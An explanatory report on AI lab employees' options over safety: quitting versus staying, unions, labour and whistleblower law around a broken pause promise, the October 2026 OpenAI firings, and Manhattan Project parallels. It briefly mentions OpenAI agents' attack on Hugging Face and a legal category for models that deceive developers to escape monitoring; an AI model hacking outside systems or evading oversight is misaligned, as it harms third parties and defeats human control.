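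The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, takes Alexander's side. He argues that companies need a lead to be able to carry out expensive monitoring, or to delay when something looks risky. If worried staff quit, the careful companies could lose both their lead and the people most likely to insist on using it for safety. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

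Plan C therefore depends on a pause too, and company leaders would have to start it when they were closest to winning. Anthropic's current policy includes roughly this kind of promise for when it is clearly ahead. Staff who stay for Plan C would have to make sure their leaders kept such a promise. Alexander concedes that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause.

Mowshowitz agrees that people should prepare for a world without a general pause, and considers this Alexander's best point, but he doubts that resignations would do much harm in that world. He expects, though he isn't certain, that reasonable versions of SURA would help even without a general pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause, since a company could pause conditionally and move its researchers to alignment and product work.

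The case for quitting depends heavily on what worried staff can achieve from inside, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of turning out well if there is a general pause. Without a pause, the chance is 60% if worried staff stay in their jobs and 50% if they quit. If they stay, a general pause has a 10% chance of happening, so the overall chance of AI turning out well is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60%, or 63%. To match that, quitting would have to raise the chance of a general pause to about 33%.

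| Chance of a good outcome without a pause, if staff stay | The same chance, if they quit | How likely a pause must be for quitting to do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 58% | 16% |
| 60% | 62% | 4% |
| 10% | 5% | 15% |

In the third row, worried staff do slightly more harm than good inside the companies, so quitting could be worthwhile even if it made a pause less likely. In the last row, someone who expects disaster without a pause, whatever staff do, needs only a modest political effect to justify quitting.

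### Whether insiders change decisions

The case for staying depends partly on who would replace the people who leave. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so if a worried applicant turns down an alignment job, someone equally good who doesn't care about existential risk will take it. Halberstadt also expects people to have far more influence inside a company than outside it.

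These two claims conflict. If an equally good replacement is waiting, the company loses little when an employee leaves and has little reason to heed a threat to quit. The argument from scarce talent holds only if replacements are hard to find. Each claim could be true of different people, since Anthropic could replace a junior engineer much more easily than its head of pretraining. But the junior engineer would also give up less influence by leaving.

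Halberstadt proposes that employees state their red lines publicly before they join, and resign together if the company crosses one. Several resignations over a named breach would probably get more attention than one person declining a job. Breaking a promise to pause could be one such red line. People on either side could accept this plan if they trusted themselves to carry it out.

Insiders have changed some company decisions. One employee pushed for what may be the largest change on record, the removal of Anthropic's binding promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI researchers probably helped to stop a political donation, but Alex Turner couldn't stop Google's Pentagon deal. These cases are decent evidence that staff can influence policy from inside, but not that they usually make it more cautious.

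Staying also does little good if employees stop trying to change what their company does. Bengio quotes Jacob Coxon, a former employee who told Time about colleagues who had accepted the race and just tried to make their own work as safe as possible. This is only one person's impression, but if it is accurate, many of the people Alexander wants to keep inside the companies aren't using their position to influence the main decisions.

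### Whether public resignations move politics

Mowshowitz thinks that quitting while raising the alarm obviously works. The best evidence is Coxon's resignation, which led to hearings and calls for new laws within weeks. But Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable departures or mass statements over safety since 2023, and the earlier ones had much less effect.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September 2026, the attack on Hugging Face and AI's breakthroughs in mathematics had made outsiders more willing to listen. If Lambert is right, an employee's warning might go unnoticed in one month and reach millions of people in another, for reasons the employee can't control.

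Coxon also had help from people who hadn't quit. According to Fortune, the response differed from earlier ones partly because Hubinger, Marks and a third Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, vouched for his account. If all three had left a year earlier, they could still have spoken, but they couldn't have confirmed what people inside the company believed. The episode is therefore better evidence for some people quitting while others stay to vouch for them than for everyone leaving.

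Alexander believes SURA reduces even the chance of a general pause. The political reaction to Coxon is so far evidence against this view, though hearings fall far short of an international agreement. A tenth resignation might also attract far less attention than the first viral one.

### Whether safety staff help or excuse the race

The case for Coxon's leaving is fairly simple because he worked on capabilities, but it is harder to say what safety staff should do. The forum essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that most safety work at AI companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment. Another essay, *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers advanced AI so much over the past decade that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

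A company can't sell a model that ignores instructions, so work that makes models better behaved also makes them easier to sell. Fixing small failures could also prevent a frightening but survivable accident that might have persuaded governments to act. Halberstadt sets out both points, along with the reply that the same research may let people safely use AI a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could. That AI could then help with the harder problems.

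OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September 2026 fits both views. The people who built the safeguards OpenAI was waiting for shortened the halt, which someone who wants AI to slow down may regret. But developers who promise to pause normally promise to stop until the safeguards are ready, so somebody has to build them. If all the safety staff had quit, OpenAI would have had to choose between a very long halt and breaking its promise, and competition would have pushed it towards breaking the promise.

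Better evidence would come from comparing a company's release dates and accident rates before and after a safety team left. OpenAI has lost several prominent safety researchers since 2024 and has kept releasing models, which suggests that it didn't need those researchers to keep going. This doesn't show whether their departures made the later models more dangerous.

### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

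Some people would object to working at a frontier developer even if their work did more good than harm. Their objection is deontological, which means it treats some acts as wrong whatever their results. Mowshowitz isn't a deontologist, but building something that might kill everyone strikes him as wrong in this sense. He thinks a person needs an extremely good reason to keep doing it.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, bases his objection on Alexander's own earlier writing, where he urged people to prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin sees racing for a lead as a method that works equally well for anyone, because any company can decide that it is the good one and speed up. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone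 did the same.

The argument for staying at the most careful developer appeals to employees at several companies. According to Nolan, Marks has said that developers keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If employees at three companies all stay because they believe theirs is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong, and all three companies keep building.

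Alexander replied that a failed attempt at a fair bargain doesn't mean the better side should surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces his comparisons. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He also dislikes Twitter but stays on it, because he doesn't want to leave it to bad people.

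Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow Mexico's government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them. In another, a company that worked on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than its competitor's.

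The two sets of comparisons differ mainly in how dangerous the better side is. A Ukrainian soldier doesn't risk killing everyone by fighting, but Pace's second company creates the same danger as the first. Alexander's comparisons fit better if a careful developer can probably keep its own model under control, and Pace's if nobody can. Evidence about safety methods could therefore sway some people, but not those who think no one has the right to take such a risk on everyone else's behalf.

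### Letters about military contracts

Most organised pressure from staff in 2026 concerned military work rather than a pause. Google and OpenAI employees wrote a joint letter about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Then, in April, more than 600 Google employees made a broader demand, asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse any Pentagon contract that used Google's AI for classified work (*The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too*, 2026).

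They had a practical reason to demand so much. Employees can't check how a customer uses a model in a secret setting, so they would struggle to monitor a promise to avoid only certain uses. Refusing all classified work would be a much clearer rule. Staff who wanted to enforce a pause could likewise ask for a halt to all training runs above a certain size, since they could more easily notice a breach.

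A staff campaign in 2018 led Google to withdraw from Project Maven, but the 2026 letters did not stop it from signing its classified deal with the Pentagon. The letters showed that hundreds of people agreed with each other, but gave Google little reason to fear losing them.

### The union at Google DeepMind

In May 2026 DeepMind's staff in Britain went further and voted to unionise, which Lovely calls a first for a frontier AI company. Unions are rare in the technology industry, and Gizmodo attributes this less to high pay than to how aggressively companies resist them.

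Unlike a petition, a union can collect dues, hire lawyers and keep pressing a demand after news coverage fades. It could also help the hundred researchers who each wait for others to leave first, because members can vote on joint action before anyone takes a risk.

British law limits what the union can force Google to discuss. A staff vote alone doesn't oblige an employer to negotiate. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition when enough of the workforce supports it. Such an order normally covers only pay, hours and holidays, so negotiations over military contracts or pauses would normally need Google's agreement.

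A lawful strike in Britain must also be mainly about matters such as pay, conditions, dismissals or how work is divided between employees. A strike purely to stop a model's development might not qualify. The "research strikes" that DeepMind's organisers have considered would be more likely to qualify if they were also about what the company can require researchers to work on.

### What US labour law protects

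The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees in the United States who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven non-union machinists whose employer had fired them for walking out of a freezing workshop. The same protection would cover US employees who organise through a looser group, such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, as long as they act over working conditions.

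The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to do things like hire, fire, discipline or assign work to other employees on the company's behalf. It also excludes independent contractors, and courts exclude managers who set company policy. A job title doesn't determine who is a supervisor, so a "Member of Technical Staff" who runs a team may count as one. A company could therefore fire some of its most valuable researchers for joining a walkout in which the act protects their junior colleagues. Someone who directs only AI agents wouldn't be a supervisor under this definition, because agents aren't employees.

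The law may not protect a demand to pause, because the demand mainly concerns the public. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that employees may campaign together on issues beyond their own workplace, but that some issues are too remote from their interests as employees to be protected. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, refused to protect two nurses who had reported excessive heat in a nursing home. It found that they were acting for the residents rather than over their own working conditions. AI staff who warn that a model could kill everyone are also warning of a danger to themselves, but a company could argue that they face this danger as members of the public rather than as employees.

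Staff could try to connect a pause to their jobs. For example, researchers who demand slower automation of AI research are also demanding not to be replaced. That connection might protect them from being fired for making the demand, but it wouldn't necessarily oblige the company to negotiate. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that an employer closing part of its business for economic reasons must bargain over the effects on workers, but not over the decision itself. A court might treat a decision to train a model similarly.

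| What US staff do together | Likely position under the act |
|---|---|
| Ask for guaranteed pay and jobs during a pause | Protected |
| Strike over layoffs caused by a pause | Protected, but the company may hire permanent replacements |
| Demand a pause to slow the automation of their own jobs | Possibly protected |
| Demand a pause only because a model endangers the public | Uncertain, and may be unprotected |
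| Come to work but refuse to help with one training run | Usually unprotected |

As the first two rows show, the law most clearly protects employees who are defending themselves against harm from a pause, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that staff will enforce one. The last row is a problem for anyone who signs the conditional pledge and then comes to work to do only safety research, because US law generally doesn't protect employees who accept their pay while refusing part of the job. A full walkout would be legally safer if the demand itself qualified for protection.

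Even a clear legal right may not deter a company from firing an employee. The usual remedy for an unlawful firing is reinstatement with back pay, often after a long case. That is a small cost for a developer that would lose $500 million a month during a pause, as in the earlier example.

### Whether a union would want a pause

A union represents its members' interests, and its members might prefer growth. Staff with large equity holdings could use a union to demand more hiring and higher bonuses, or to resist a pause that threatened both. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that many American unions see reasons to back the AI industry, despite predictions that AI will destroy jobs. Unions have put jobs first in other industries too. The Laborers' International Union of North America supported the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which environmental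 groups opposed, because the project would have given the union's members construction work.

One participant in *Unions for AI safety?*, a forum discussion, said they knew of no union that had prioritised speeding up AI. This is weak evidence, because until 2026 no frontier developer's staff had voted to form a union. Another participant gave further reasons for doubt. Workers commonly organise over dangers to themselves and much less often over harm to the public, such as pollution. If safety-minded people move to the most careful company, unions at other companies will have fewer of them. Companies may also stop hiring such people if managers come to see them as a group that wants to slow everything down.

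The first of these doubts is less serious at DeepMind, where concern about harm to other people was one of the motives for organising. DeepMind's ordinary researchers also have less money at stake in a pause than staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. But opposing military contracts doesn't commit the union to a position on a pause, and its members might split if a pause were proposed.

A union could still help enforce a pause promise without taking a position on it. Many union contracts forbid the employer to fire anyone without good cause and let an independent arbitrator decide disputes. An engineer fired for refusing to start a training run that broke the company's own safety framework would have a reasonable case in arbitration, even if most union members wanted the run to go ahead.

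## Whistleblowing on a broken pause promise

An engineer can refuse to start a forbidden training run, but an employee who discovers that a run continued despite the promised pause has to decide whom to tell. American law protects some disclosures much better than others.

Suppose that Dana, an engineer in San Francisco, keeps the chips running at a frontier AI developer. The company has promised to stop training any model that can break into well-defended computer systems until new safeguards pass a test. Three weeks ago it announced that its latest model could do this and that training had stopped. Dana can see from her logs that the run continued under a different name. As far as she knows, the safeguards still haven't passed.

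Most American whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish employees for reporting that the employer has broken the law. A pause promise is usually voluntary, so a company that breaks one may have done nothing illegal. In that case, the company could probably fire an employee for reporting it, since most employers in California can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

### When a broken promise is illegal

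California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it illegal for some AI developers to break certain safety promises. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025), developers with revenues above $500 million that train models using computing power above a set threshold must write, implement and comply with safety protocols. If Dana's company included its pause promise in the framework it published under SB 53, it broke the law by failing to pause.

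But the promise may be in a different document. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a legal compliance framework alongside their better-known voluntary policies, so Dana would have to check which one contains the promise. The company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

| What the company did | Whether it violated SB 53 |
|---|---|
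| Broke a promise in its SB 53 framework | Yes, unless it had already changed the framework |
| Broke a promise in a separate voluntary policy | Not by that alone |
| Broke a promise its chief executive made in an interview | Not by that alone |
| Falsely announced that it had stopped training | Probably, because the law forbids misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk |

Dana's strongest evidence may therefore be the announcement. Late changes to the bill, listed in a California Assembly analysis, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. Executives who announced a halt knowing that the run continued could hardly claim that exemption.

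The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The developer in the earlier example, which loses $500 million in each month of a pause, would lose $1 million in about 90 minutes. A fine that small would not deter it, but the law could still help enforce a promise by making it safer for employees to report a breach.

How much it protects them depends on their job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the act protects any employee with a California employment contract who reports a violation of it. When a catastrophic danger involves no violation, the act protects only "covered employees" who report it, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute considers it unclear who counts as one. Dana probably doesn't, because her job is to keep the chips running.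 This is a serious weakness, since infrastructure engineers may be the first to see that a run has continued.

Even covered employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is "specific and substantial". *California § 1107* (2025), part of the state's Labor Code, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who knows only that the company skipped a test might struggle to meet that standard. SB 53 does not protect contractors, because legislators removed them in late amendments. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised these amendments for narrowing who is eligible.

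### Reporting inside the company

Dana could start with her manager or the company's reporting channel, since there may be an innocent explanation. When OpenAI halted its largest planned run in July 2026, it let smaller runs and tests continue, and Dana may be looking at something similar. A colleague who knows the project could settle the question in an hour.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for covered employees to report concerns. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its response, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025). It must also give its officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to send the summary to that person, as Tech Policy Press notes.

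Some developers also publish their own procedures for raising concerns. OpenAI released its policy in October 2024 and has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its RSP lets staff bypass the officer who runs the policy. Google's code of conduct, which covers DeepMind, forbids retaliation and directs staff to managers, human resources or an ethics helpline. These are general promises from the employer, so an employee who doubts that the company keeps its promises has reason to doubt these too.

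Anonymity may not protect Dana for long. If only 12 people can see the logs, her report narrows the list of suspects to 12. It also warns whoever disguised the run that someone has noticed.

She also has to be careful about whom she tells. California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports a suspected violation to a supervisor or to someone at the company with authority to investigate it, but not one who complains only to a coworker without that authority. Copying thousands of confidential files to prove her case would be even riskier, because it would give the company a separate reason to fire her.

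### Going to the board

If her managers do nothing, Dana could take her concern to the board. At OpenAI, she would go to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how it became an independent board committee that year, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter's oversight became a key part of the agreements under which California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure.

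According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, these agreements also require OpenAI's directors to decide safety and security issues based only on the company's mission of benefiting humanity, ignoring shareholders' financial interests. The directors couldn't properly use the expense of a pause as a reason to dismiss a report like Dana's. But the committee's best-known power is to halt a model's release, which wouldn't by itself end a training run.

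Directors also depend on managers for most of what they know, so a report from an engineer could be very valuable to them. But managers might punish her for going over their heads. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, said that he shared a memo about weak security with the board after a major security incident and that human resources gave him an official warning for it, as Mowshowitz recounts. SB 53, which didn't exist then, protects employees who report to certain people, including anyone "with authority over the covered employee". That arguably includes directors, though a company could dispute it.

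### Telling a regulator

Dana can go to the state without waiting for the company to respond. Under the California Labor Code, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General or federal authorities, among others, and the state's general whistleblower law lets any employee report a suspected violation to a government agency. She is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, even if she turns out to be wrong.

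She should probably talk to a lawyer first. Federal trade secrets law lets employees disclose secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of the law. The lawyer could also work out whether her case depends on the broken framework or the false announcement.

If the company fired a covered employee for making a protected report, the employee could sue and, if they won, recover legal fees. Once the employee showed that the report had contributed to the firing, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. California's general law gives Dana a similar advantage in court. But a lawsuit can take years, and the training run might finish in weeks.

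California also has an office that accepts reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public, but a secret training run might not qualify. Under California's *Labor Code section 1107*, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury. SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

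New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Legislators dropped a section on whistleblowers before passing the bill, but New York's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer with no safety duties might therefore be better protected in New York than in California.

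Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has also covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. The act doesn't mention pause promises, but it requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that helps them show they comply. Under the code, a developer should proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by criteria it set in advance. If a developer trained a model past its own stopping point, that could be good evidence that it broke these rules.

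The European Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports, so Dana could send it one from San Francisco. The EU's whistleblower directive probably wouldn't stop an American company from firing someone in California, but it would protect a colleague in Dublin much more. British law covers DeepMind's London staff, and it protects reports of a danger to health or safety even when nobody has broken a law.

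The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate by Chuck Grassley in May 2025, would close the gap most directly. It would protect employees and contractors who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to involve breaking any existing law. Workers who won a case could get their jobs back with double back pay, and an employment contract couldn't waive these rights. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Even under this law, proving that the company broke its promise might not be enough to protect Dana. She would need reason to believe that the continued run was dangerous.

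### Misleading investors or customers

A company that lies about a voluntary pause may break laws that aren't about AI. If Dana's employer is listed on a stock market, as Anthropic has been since November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects her when she reports suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. This protection doesn't depend on her job title, so it is useful to engineers who aren't covered employees under SB 53.

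A whistleblower would need to reasonably believe that the company misled investors about something important to them. Breaking a promise is not fraud if the company's leaders meant it when they made it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as ordinary corporate optimism. A false statement that a particular training run has stopped is much easier to challenge.

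The company could argue that investors wouldn't have minded that training continued, or would even have been pleased. Anthropic's investors could hardly be surprised if it declined to pause alone, given what its prospectus seems to say. But investors might still care about a false announcement of a pause, because its discovery could lead to lawsuits or a government crackdown.

Staff at private companies have a narrower option. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and private companies can also defraud investors, for instance in a tender offer. If a tip leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million, the whistleblower receives between 10% and 30% of that money. A $50 million penalty would bring Dana between $5 million and $15 million, more than the $2 million of unvested shares that the employee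 in the earlier example would lose by quitting. But she might wait years for the money, and most tips lead to no award.

Consumer protection law may offer another route. The Federal Trade Commission has long used the US ban on deceiving consumers against companies that broke their own voluntary privacy promises. The commission could treat a false claim about a pause similarly if the claim affected people's decisions to use the product. California's general whistleblower law would protect Dana for reporting the claim to the commission, provided she had reasonable cause to suspect a violation. Nobody seems to have tested this argument on a pause promise, so relying on it would be a considerable risk for her.

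### Outside evaluators and the October 2026 firings

An outside evaluator, hired to test the company's models or check its safety work, could probably understand Dana's logs in a day, while an official might need months. But SB 53 does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators. Unless the company has authorised Dana to talk to them, sharing the logs could look like an ordinary leak.

Even employees whose job is to talk to evaluators can get into trouble. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. OpenAI had let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had published a detailed report in late August.

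Korbak said the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR had been his job. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to humans. He said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking its intellectual property, which he denied doing. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details before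 sharing documents.

Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. The department did not, and the executive's messages appeared alongside her own. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

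OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. METR declined to comment on the firings.

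Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluator, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. An employee can share too much with an evaluator while sincerely trying to help. The three said that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was writing its rules as it went along. If so, they may have broken a rule without knowing it, or OpenAI may have applied a new rule to earlier conduct.

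The timing of the firings looked bad for OpenAI because two days earlier its president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with independent evaluators. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), by three supporters of whistleblowers, argued that the firings show why voluntary arrangements can't be trusted. But the timing is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to punish cooperation with evaluators, because a company with that motive would have had good reason to wait.

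None of the three says OpenAI fired them for reporting a broken pause promise. Their case matters for Dana because OpenAI cited its rules on information, and almost any useful report about a secret training run would contain confidential information. As safety staff, they were probably covered employees under SB 53. The act would protect them for raising concerns about catastrophic dangers with their managers, but it doesn't mention conversations with METR.

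### Whether the firings silenced others

Korbak and colleagues said in their letter of 8 October that the firings had made their former coworkers at OpenAI afraid to speak. They had an interest in making the firings look harmful, but they also knew many of the people they were describing. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". In a memo circulated by OpenAI, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, including open discussion of safety, and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns.

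The three feared that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR or limit evaluators' access. OpenAI didn't end the work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR would examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

The fear about access was more accurate. Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says the November terms give nobody access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring the company in before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

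An engineer like Dana at OpenAI probably couldn't tell Apollo in confidence about a secret run. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A tip could still be useful if it told Apollo which records to ask for.

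Some staff kept talking after the firings, including the OpenAI employees who spoke anonymously to Axios in November. These cases provide little evidence about people who decided to keep quiet.

OpenAI's directors could look for better evidence in the quarterly summaries of internal reports that SB 53 requires the company to send them, comparing the months before and after October. A sharp fall in reports would be worrying, although it could also mean there were fewer problems. The directors could also ask former staff, who have less to lose by answering honestly.

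### Going to the press

Publicity could force the company to respond within hours, but in the United States the company could then fire Dana and might sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. Neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law lists journalists among the people an employee may safely tell. Unlike Jacob Coxon, who could warn the world about AI without revealing any secrets, Dana would have to reveal one to make her point.

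The EU directive offers more protection. It protects people who go public after an official report has led to no appropriate action, usually within three months. It also protects people who go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence.

The June 2024 *Right to Warn* letter asked the companies for something similar. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and six signed anonymously. The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated.

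They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to let staff criticise them openly. They also wanted staff to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Finally, they asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after those routes had failed.

The letter drew attention to a problem that lawmakers then took up. That summer, US senators asked OpenAI, among other things, whether it would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). SB 53 later required large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and Grassley's bill addresses the focus of existing whistleblower protections on illegal conduct. The letter's influence is hard to judge because the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements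 had begun a few weeks earlier.

No frontier developer seems to have accepted the demand about confidential information. The companies have a reasonable objection, since an employee who misjudges what is safe to publish could help a rival or a criminal. Dana could limit this danger by revealing only that the run had continued and leaving out how the model works.

She could also contact a journalist anonymously, but the company might then suspect someone else. Korbak, Wang and Balesni felt they had to deny being the source of a September article in The Information about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and said they didn't know who was.

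## Scientists and engineers who tried to stop their own organisations' projects

Dana's report about the secret training run would achieve nothing if it never reached anyone who could stop the run. Scientists who worked on the atomic bomb and engineers who worked on the space shuttle had this problem. Staff at Google and at a Scottish engine factory had more success, though their employers had less to lose by conceding.

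### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, to help prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave.

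In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalls that the intelligence chief at the Los Alamos laboratory responded with a thick file of allegations that he was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily disproved this, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. On the way, a box containing all his research notes and letters vanished from a train.

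In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Many others had also joined mainly because they feared a German bomb, and Rotblat asked some of them why they stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most scientists there had no moral qualms.

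Nearly all of the Manhattan Project's scientists kept working after Germany, their rival, was out of the race. AI staff who say they oppose a pause only because a careless rival might win could do the same if that rival dropped out. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was still at war with Japan, but people who start a project for one reason can easily find other reasons to finish it.

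Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project. He couldn't have persuaded colleagues to follow him, because they didn't know why he had gone.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government used the atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating it to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island, before any use against Japan. The scientists thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. Without an agreement, they expected other countries to catch up with the United States in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

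James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide told him, falsely, that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away. Franck left it with an assistant. Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising the report for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), nobody is certain that Stimson ever saw the report.

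A panel of four senior physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, was advising the government on scientific matters. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, acknowledged that their colleagues disagreed but saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The committee advising Stimson sided with the panel on 21 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

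Leo Szilard, another of the seven, then tried to reach President Truman. He had helped to start the project by drafting the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to pursue atomic power. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the full terms and had refused to surrender. He had first wanted to rule out its use altogether, but he softened the text over several drafts.

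The final Chicago version of Szilard's petition has 70 names, including his own. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest describes signing a related version at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Decades later, he searched the archives and counted about 152 signatures on three versions, at least 67 of them from Oak Ridge. He counted 67 on the final Chicago version, slightly fewer than on the published list.

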